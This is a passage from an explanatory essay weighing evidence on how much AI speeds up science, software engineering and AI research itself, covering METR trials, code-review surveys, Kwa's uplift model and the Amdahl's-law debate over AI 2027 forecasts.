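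Nobody knows how many papers the limit of five kept out, and submissions doubled in spite of it. A limit per author does nothing about people who used to submit no papers and now submit one. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, has a rule aimed at these newcomers. By the STOC committee's count, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. To "rate-limit" submissions, as it puts it, ICLR now allows each author up to 20 papers, but only one on which nobody has the publication record to serve as a reviewer. Groups that include a potential reviewer can submit more, so the number of papers depends partly on the number of people able to review them.

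*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) argues that AI tools can also make conference reviews faster and better. If they improve reviewing as much as they have writing, the queue need not grow, but STOC's committee evidently did not want to count on that for 2027.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Laboratory science has a similar imbalance, according to *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The study combined 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of scientists. It reports that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week, and that bottlenecks are moving downstream to physical experiments and validation.

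The seven-hour figure is an average among researchers who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). These researchers made up about three quarters of respondents, according to a Chinese news report, Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). If the rest saved nothing, the average for all respondents was closer to five hours.

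The share of researchers with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses is also a little smaller than some summaries suggest. Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, puts it at "nearly half", but the exact figure is 41%. On a separate question, 44%, also a large minority, said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years.

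The survey recruited 637 scientists in the United States and Britain through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* points out. The answers also depend on respondents' memories of their work several years ago. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory lost money or staff. The survey is therefore consistent with a moving bottleneck, but it does not measure how much of the movement AI caused.

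A longer list of hypotheses isn't necessarily a problem, either, because a scientist can drop the weak ones without losing anything. Code changes in a review queue, by contrast, are finished work that somebody wants to use. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine how good the hypotheses were, though he suspects many are worth considering. If he is right, laboratories need a good way to choose among them, because testing capacity limits how many they can pursue.

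Checking AI's output also takes time. Among the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall. In some fields, this checking is the downstream bottleneck. For example, the only way to find out whether a predicted protein works is to make it and test it in a living system.

Some scientists may be adapting by choosing questions that are easier to test. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas. Safer projects could keep the number of finished studies rising while the average study becomes less valuable, and counting studies would not reveal that decline.

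AI research has an advantage over biology here, because most of its experiments run on computers. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can go from hypothesis to test entirely on computers. But they still need people to verify the results, and they have their own bottlenecks, including access to computing power, the cost of large simulations, and the availability of good data and benchmarks.

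## Faster coding and what it does to engineering output

Faster coding helps a company only when the code works and ends up in software that people use. Before that happens, somebody has to tell the agent what to write, wait for it, read and test the result, get a colleague to review it, and merge it into the shared codebase. Afterwards, somebody has to fix whatever it breaks.

Suppose a change takes an engineer five hours by hand, three of them spent writing code. If an agent wrote the code without taking any of the engineer's time, the change would take two hours, a speedup of 2.5. If the engineer instead spends 20 minutes on the prompt, 10 waiting, 45 reading the agent's code and 30 correcting it, the change takes three and three quarter hours, a speedup of 1.33. Another hour and a quarter of corrections would bring the total back to five hours.

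### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

In one well-known experiment, AI tools made developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They had an average of five years' experience with the large, mature open-source projects they worked on. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

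Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speedup of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

METR staff labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reading AI output and doing nothing visible. Reading and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes also losing time in everyday work by looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying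 there long after it had finished, but says this happened much less during the trial.

The result applies to tools from February to June 2025, and to developers who had little to learn from an AI about their own projects. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown was greater on the tasks developers knew best, and they say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They measured only the time of the developer who wrote the code, including revisions after review, but not the reviewer's time.

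### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

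Both later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the figures suggest, because some developers stayed out of the trial and others kept tasks out of it. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

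A few missing tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would cut seven of them to 1.8 hours each and three to 12 minutes each. A trial of all ten would show a 34% reduction in total time. If the developer withholds the three that AI helps with most, the trial would show a 10% reduction.

METR also had trouble with the tasks it did receive. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, who most resemble the staff of an AI company.

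An easier method is to look at work people did with AI and estimate how long it would have taken without it. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound, because people choose tasks on which they expect AI to help and do some things only because AI makes them easy. In a sample of eight code changes, 3.5 were work that the staff member would not otherwise have done.

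METR also gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at four times the normal speed and another four in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times. But this figure measures time saved only if the researcher would have done all 16 hours of coding by hand.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced output that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also treats its estimates as an upper bound, for much the same reasons. The estimates are rough, too, with the highest of three models' estimates for the typical change 2.5 times the lowest.

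### The cost to reviewers and teams

The time a developer saves by writing code with AI may be less than the extra time a colleague spends reviewing it. In the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company with widespread access to AI (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). Of those asked, 62% had found it difficult to keep up with the changes they were supposed to review, and 18% had not. Compared with before their colleagues used AI to write code, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said easier.

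The developers also compared how often they met particular problems:

| Problem in review | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain the change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
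| The description left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions have improved, presumably because AI writes them, but most of the other problems have become more common. These are the perceptions of the 9% of developers who responded, not counts of actual faults.

AI can help with reviewing too. In the same survey, 82% of respondents had used it for reviews, and far more thought it had made their reviews better and faster than thought it had made them worse and slower. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. If so, the comparison can't show whether AI helps them.

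Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as its staff produce more code, and it calls this a sign of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. After checking past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is valuable, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but other checks are still needed to catch the rest.

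Automated tests catch only some of what a human reviewer would object to. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, an agent's fix counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. According to METR's *Notes*, as of March 2026, project maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the passing fixes by recent agents. Scores on such benchmarks therefore overstate how many fixes are ready to merge without further work.

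Studies of open-source projects use records of what people did, so they avoid the problems of surveys. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examines projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Occasional contributors wrote more code, while core contributors made 19% fewer code submissions of their own and did 6.5% more reviewing. Submitted changes needed only 2.4% more revision. The main downside in this case was the demand on the experts' time, which a count of total contributions would not show.

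The amount of review that AI-assisted code needs seems to depend heavily on the developer's experience. Ghafoor and Bangash (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, studied 22,953 changes by people using coding agents. Changes from less experienced users drew 4.52 times as many review comments and stayed open 5.16 times as long as those from experienced users, and projects accepted fewer of them. Everyone in the comparison used AI, so the study can't show how much of the gap existed before they did. Still, the results suggest that a company can't give agents to beginners and expect its reviewers to keep up.

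Faster coding can slow later work if it produces messy code, which is harder to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. Adopters added 1.84 times as many lines, and their code became about 9% more complex. The added complexity slowed development, but the paper estimates that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the whole gain. A 9% increase is far below that, though complexity could still reach that level if it keeps building up.

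The broadest evidence on whole teams comes from DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In DORA's 2024 data, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput. By 2025 it was associated with higher throughput, but also with more instability (RedMonk, 2025; Harvey, *DORA 2025*, 2025), meaning broadly that more changes failed or needed repair. These are correlations, so teams that were already fast may have adopted AI sooner.

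Counting merged changes can make the gains look much larger. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that AI use was associated with 98% more merged changes but only 21% more completed tasks, and no improvement in delivery by the organisation as a whole. This is a vendor's data, but it fits the academic evidence that much of the extra output gets held up or takes up time elsewhere.

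Companies are trying to increase the capacity of the stages that follow coding. Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled, and in response the company changed how it tests software, watches for faults and undoes bad releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Shared infrastructure is also under pressure. Anthropic points out that developers submitted about a billion sets of changes to the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

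### Why 80% of the code is not a fivefold speedup

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. People who write a fifth of their code themselves would finish their work five times as fast only if directing and checking Claude took no time, the company still wanted the same code as before, and staff did nothing but code.

AI can write 80% of an engineer's merged code whether or not the engineer's output has grown. An engineer who wrote 100 lines a day before AI might still merge 100 lines, 80 of them from the agent, because prompting and checking take as long as typing did. Or the engineer might merge 800 lines a day, 640 of them from the agent.

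The share of code written by AI also stops being informative as it approaches 100%. Kwa notes that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when staff merged 2.5 times as much code per person as they had before AI. By the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times the pre-AI amount. Output per person more than tripled between those dates, while the AI share could not have doubled because it was already above half.

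Even the share depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put it at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production. Other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so low-value code shouldn't get in.

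Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic got a more reliable service, but it didn't save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on the fixes.

### From eight times the code to an estimate of uplift

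Estimating uplift requires at least three more facts: how much more code people produce in total, what share of their time they used to spend coding, and how much the extra code is worth. In the note *Because 8 ≈ e²*, Kwa takes the increase in code from Anthropic, guesses the share of time spent coding, and uses economic models to estimate the value of the extra code.

The simplest of these models is the Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power equal to its share. If AI helps with code and nothing else, it gives

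U = M^β

where U is a researcher's uplift, M is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Kwa sets β at 50%, roughly the median guess of the people Kwa asked. With M at 8, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If that were true, staff could have used at most twice as much code, because the other half of their work would have held them back. But they merged eight times as much. Either extra code partly makes up for a shortage of other work, for example by letting a researcher run a check instead of reasoning it out, or much of the code has little value.

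Kwa first explores the more optimistic possibility by varying the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0 and Cobb–Douglas to σ = 1.

| σ | Implied speedup of coding, per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
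| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other work, so producing eight times as much code would require an enormous speedup in coding. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, so the uplift barely changes with σ.

This is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of a small change in σ on the logarithm of U is proportional to

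−ln M + (ln M)²/2

which is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's 8 happens to be close to that, hence the note's title.

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.87 if β was 30% and 4.29 if it was 70%. Any β below a third gives an uplift below 2. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β, which Anthropic could reduce by publishing how its staff divided their time before AI.

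Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Using a rough middle value of 1.83, Kwa reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.

Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks Kwa reads too much into a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The Cobb–Douglas formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush still finds a twofold uplift for individual researchers plausible, and Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Kwa leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of a researcher's job, which would raise the figure. None of these numbers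 measures the speedup in Anthropic's overall progress, which also depends on its chips.

### What people say about their own uplift

Surveys are an easier way to estimate how much AI helps people, but the answers are probably too high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR expected this gap, because people use AI to make things like interactive dashboards, which would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much to the project.

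Even the answers about value may be inflated. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results from two, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

The clearest evidence that developers overestimate their time savings is still the 2025 trial, in which they believed they had saved 20% of their time but had lost 19%. METR says that surveys also tend to give higher figures than field experiments. But most of those experiments used older tools than the surveys covered, so some of the difference could be real progress. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured gains for the same people. Some of its developers said that working with AI took less effort, which would be easy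 to mistake for taking less time.

The time savings developers report can also fall while the tools improve. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Developers may now spend more of the saved time checking the output, or they may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

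Anthropic's poll of research staff, which had a median answer of about 4, covered the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. That should exclude most of the optional dashboards, but the answers still depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

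## Research work that still depends on people

If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, as Kwa assumes, the other half went to tasks that coding agents speed up much less. Much of that work requires what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and experiments are worth the time and chips.

Choosing a question is the clearest example of research work that still depends on people. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes people exploring data, building intuitions and starting large training runs on little more than a hunch. AI agents could start such runs too, but Lambert expects them to be better at rapid trial and error to improve narrow scores. That improves a model gradually, but he doubts it would have led anyone to train GPT-3.

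The next step is to choose an experiment that can answer the question. Suppose a new mix of training text raises a model's score on a mathematics test. The text may have made the model better at mathematics, or it may have contained some of the test questions. Training a second model on the same text would raise the score again in either case. Testing the first model on newly written questions would show which explanation is right, and it would take far less compute. An agent that can run either experiment overnight saves little time if it picks the wrong one.

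Even a good experiment can give unclear results. Suppose a change raises a score by two points, but scores vary with a standard deviation of two points between training runs that differ only in their random starting values. A single comparison is very weak evidence. The researcher would need about eight runs of each version for a two-point difference to be twice its standard error, a common rough threshold. Somebody has to decide whether the change is promising enough to justify sixteen runs.

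Teams also have to combine their results. Ten changes that each help on their own can be combined in 1,024 ways, and some of the changes will probably interfere with each other. No company can try every combination in a large model. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) describes getting many ideas to work together as what the best researchers do, and as a very different skill from improving a single score.

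People also have to tell agents what to do and check what comes back. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. That would leave people with the "interstitial tasks" between them, which are essential but hard to formalise. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people a chance to oversee the work.

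AI could work on any of these stages. In Anthropic's safety project, agents designed every experiment after people had picked the problem. The dispute is about how much of the work will continue at human speed, and for how long.

### Newman's objection to AI 2027

Even a tiny remainder matters if the claimed speedup is large enough. Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for Writely, which became Google Docs, made this case in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). The essay criticises AI 2027, a scenario and forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the same year. They estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, and how many times faster AI would make research at each milestone. Newman summarises their median estimates:

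| Milestone | Years people would need from the previous milestone | Speedup of AI research once AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 2.5 to 6.25, with compute still growing | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence, much better than the best person at every mental task | 95 | 2,000 |

At 250 times the human pace, the last 95 years would take less than five months. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not claim this would probably happen by 2027. Lifland put the chance of superintelligence by the end of that year at about 20%. According to the company blog Apolo, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI's boost to AI research was among the things that fell below forecast.

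Newman objects that speedups of this size require almost every part of the work to get faster. Besides experiments, AI development includes many other tasks, such as cleaning data and trying models out informally to see how they feel to use. Teaching a model law or business planning may require experts in those fields. Some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others.

In the comments on the essay, Newman gives an example with 200 activities, each taking up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the last ten. Those ten account for at least 1% of the work, so AI research can become at most 100 times faster. If all 200 activities were the same size, the ten would account for 5% of the work, and the limit would be 20 times.

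Work can be sped up 2,000 times overall only if no more than 0.05% of it still happens at human speed. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is one hour, and the rest of the work would have to take no time at all.

The ten awkward activities are hypothetical, and Newman doesn't claim to know how many there really are. Newman, who posts on the LessWrong forum as snewman, has been a software engineer for 35 years but has not worked on AI. In the essay, Newman asks for a full list of what AI development involves, and Epoch AI's inventory of more than sixty tasks is a start.

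### Could AI get around the slow steps?

One reader asked whether Amdahl's law could work in AI's favour, since AI may be strongest where people are slowest. Suppose a project has 200 activities that can run in parallel, and people need a year for each of the first 199 and a hundred years for the last. An AI that needed two years for each of the 199 but only one year for the last could finish in two years instead of a hundred.

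This works if all 200 activities can be done at the same time. If they had to be done one after another, people would need 299 years and the AI would need 399. Newman replied that AI research has no single serial task of this kind, and challenged the reader to name one. Without such a task, AI's strength in any one activity can save at most the time that activity takes.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had already answered the Amdahl objection differently. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments far better than people do but doesn't help with running them, which takes half of researchers' time. Such an AI could still more than double the pace of progress, because each experiment would be worth more.

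Better choices can speed up research even when no stage becomes faster. Suppose one in five of the ten-week projects described earlier produces a useful result, so each useful result takes an average of 50 weeks. If better choices raise the success rate to two in five, the average falls to 25 weeks. If coding also becomes ten times faster, the average falls to 16 weeks, a speedup of 3.1 over the original 50. This is consistent with Amdahl's law because the team does less work for each useful result.

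However, choosing well can raise the speedup in this example only to 5, or 7.8 with the faster coding, because every project then succeeds. Any further gain has to come from better projects. One commenter thinks there is a lot of room for that, and guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses compute ten times as effectively as the median one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap would use compute a hundred times as effectively as that employee. This is an extrapolation from a guess, which the commenter trusts because gains don't seem to slow down within the human range.

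Newman accepts that choosing experiments well can make up for some slow steps, but doubts it can make up for all of them. It doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a model's answers to subjective questions have improved. Newman also expects AI to become good at choosing experiments long after it becomes good at carrying them out, so better choices may not ease the bottleneck until late.

Companies could also rearrange the work around whatever AI does fastest. In an earlier discussion with Newman, another LessWrong user imagined two equally good lines of research, where AI makes one 30 times faster and doesn't help with the other. If researchers keep dividing their time equally, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2. If they all move to the faster line, the speedup could exceed a factor of 10, depending on how quickly returns there diminish. Newman agreed that this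 would have some effect.

The plan works only if the two lines lead to equally useful improvements. A reader of the later essay suggested that AI might avoid slow methods altogether and make its discoveries by training very small models very quickly. Newman answered that those discoveries might improve some aspects of large models but not other important ones.

A commenter on a different LessWrong post calls Amdahl arguments a "midwit trap" (a mistake typical of moderately clever people), citing Gustafson's point that people with more resources take on new problems. But the commenter accepts the argument for AI that still needs human help with some tasks, and thinks it fails only once AI has automated a whole field.

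### When the milestone is full automation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind by pointing out that, under the milestones' definitions, a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform human researchers even at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. It also has to be much faster than they are. If AI did Newman's ten awkward activities only as well as people but 30 times as fast, the limit in that example would rise from 100 to 3,000.

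Newman objected that having many fast AI agents is useless if their work falls below a certain quality. A company whose agents choose experiments badly would still need people to choose the experiments. Greenblatt answered that such agents would not count as superhuman AI researchers. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Newman conceded this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone.

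Greenblatt's reply leaves open how soon anyone can build such an AI. Greenblatt thinks it would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman points out that people would have to build it without its help, so activities that are hard to automate would delay the milestone instead of slowing progress afterwards. Greenblatt suspects that AI 2027's speedups are too high and that its estimates of the time people would need are somewhat too long. On balance, this suggests slower progress than in the scenario.

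How long the delay lasts depends partly on how uneven AI's abilities are. Lifland expects them to be fairly even. A coding task that takes a person months has vague goals and few intermediate results that are easy to grade, so an AI that mastered such tasks would probably be good at other vague work too.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a large advantage for AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that by the end of the year AI will succeed half the time on such tasks even when they would take a person years or decades, but that 90% reliability will be limited to tasks closer to hours or days. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the gap between clean and messy work is still one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting when AI will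 match people on all kinds of work. Newman also now regards progress on messy tasks as a crux.

Newman still finds the very high speedups hard to believe. A reply to the follow-up essay tries to make them more intuitive by imagining an AI company with the same compute as OpenAI but only 300 employees, all mediocre, who think and write code a hundred times more slowly than normal. That company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI. If worse and slower researchers can slow a company down that much, the reply argues, better and faster ones should be able to speed it up.

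By Amdahl's formula, however, slowing people down has a much larger effect than speeding them up. If half of the work depends on people, making them a hundred times slower makes the whole process about 50 times slower, while making them a hundred times faster makes it only 1.98 times faster. The slow company is therefore good evidence that researchers matter, but it doesn't show how much a company would gain from faster ones. Newman answered that the work might involve activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

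### Lambert's case for friction

Lambert accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but expects friction to make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Lambert says a runaway process requires that AI can keep improving itself, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that no friction builds up. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

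Some of the friction arises because agents can automate only a narrow range of research. An agent can keep lowering a model's measured error, but users may not find the model any more useful. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the gain must not damage other abilities. While working on the Tülu 3 model, Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that the team could not have reached by steadily improving a score.

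More agents also produce more repetition, and people still fight over resources inside companies. Lambert adds an argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that understanding intelligence gets harder as science progresses. Allen's evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support because patent counts depend on law and business as well as creativity. Even if each researcher finds fewer ideas over time, a company that adds thousands of capable agents might still find more in total. Lambert's experience of training models is better evidence, although it doesn't measure how large the losses are.

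As of September 2026, Lambert expected designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster in the near future (*Where I stand on RSI*, 2026). Lambert expected smaller gains in forming hypotheses and building intuition, because people would get only slightly better at understanding things, and because much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards. Lambert doesn't estimate how much of a project the experiment cycle takes up. If the cycle becomes ten times faster and the rest of the work doesn't speed up, the overall speedup is 2.2 times if the cycle takes 60% of the project and 5.3 times if it takes 90%.

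Other researchers disagree about how long these human steps will matter. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three of them when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. According to an AI-written summary that Lambert published, John Schulman said about two years. Beren Millidge found that plausible if AI could run successive experiments and learn from the results. Charlie O'Neill said five to ten years, because researchers would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next.

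Lambert predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026) that AI would be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run models across many chips. Much of this work has clear measures of success, such as training speed or the cost of an answer. Lambert expects good ideas to become much more valuable by comparison as execution becomes easier.

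If better judgement raises the success rate of the ten-week projects from one in five to two in five, the team gets about one more useful result a year at the old coding speed. With coding ten times faster, the team completes more projects, so the same improvement adds about 1.6 a year.

Lambert also thinks AI could automate some of the research into better ideas. Lambert thinks it reasonable to expect that within two or three years AI will take over research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, at least for choosing network designs and data for current kinds of models. Lambert's remaining disagreement with people who expect an explosion is largely about whether improving such models would lead to a fundamentally different one.

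### The comparison with mathematics

Pure mathematics is a good test of the idea that the variety of tasks in research limits how much AI can speed it up. Mathematicians also do many different things, but they don't have to train a model to test an idea, and a computer can check a formal proof. The commenter who guessed at a hundredfold gain from better judgement imagines a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, running at a thousand times human speed. The commenter expects mathematics to progress more than a thousand times faster, because the copies could do anything the originals could. If AI research can't speed up as much, the reason would have to be a shortage of compute.

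AI has since made enormous progress in mathematics without anything like that population. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI development is about to advance in the same way, and cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier.

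Patel concedes that AI has made most of its progress on proofs and counterexamples, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and Patel thinks AI companies need it even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas an AI company will use any recipe that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain it.

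Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers had identified attention, which lets a network pass information across long stretches of text, before the transformer paper appeared in 2017. Patel expects AI to be very good at finding combinations of existing ideas, because it is persistent and knows many neighbouring fields. But the right combination is easier to recognise in hindsight. In 2015 an AI would have had to test many combinations that led nowhere, or know which ones to skip.

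Cindy Wu argues that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. A mathematician with a precise conjecture has already done this part. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that AI research has good measures too, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements made for one task also tend to help with others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, and it proved useful for much else.

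That is a strong answer for pretraining, where better prediction has long come with better models. It is weaker for the qualities people want in a finished assistant because, as Lambert points out, better prediction doesn't guarantee a more useful model. A model also has to do well on many measures at once, unlike a proof, which only has to be correct.

Data is another point of dispute. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs. Patel says most of the improvement in public datasets came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If so, Newman's worry about needing outside experts matters less for pretraining. It could still matter for judging a model's answers in fields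 such as health care, where experts may be the only people who can spot a mistake.

Mathematics also has human bottlenecks, as the large number of submissions to STOC suggests. In a June 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, Patel discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough. AI companies can find out sooner whether a new training method works, but checking it costs more than checking a proof. An agent can run a thousand formal proofs through a proof checker, but to evaluate a thousand ideas for training a large model, it has to try them on small models and then judge which results will hold at full size.

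## When more of one input can replace another

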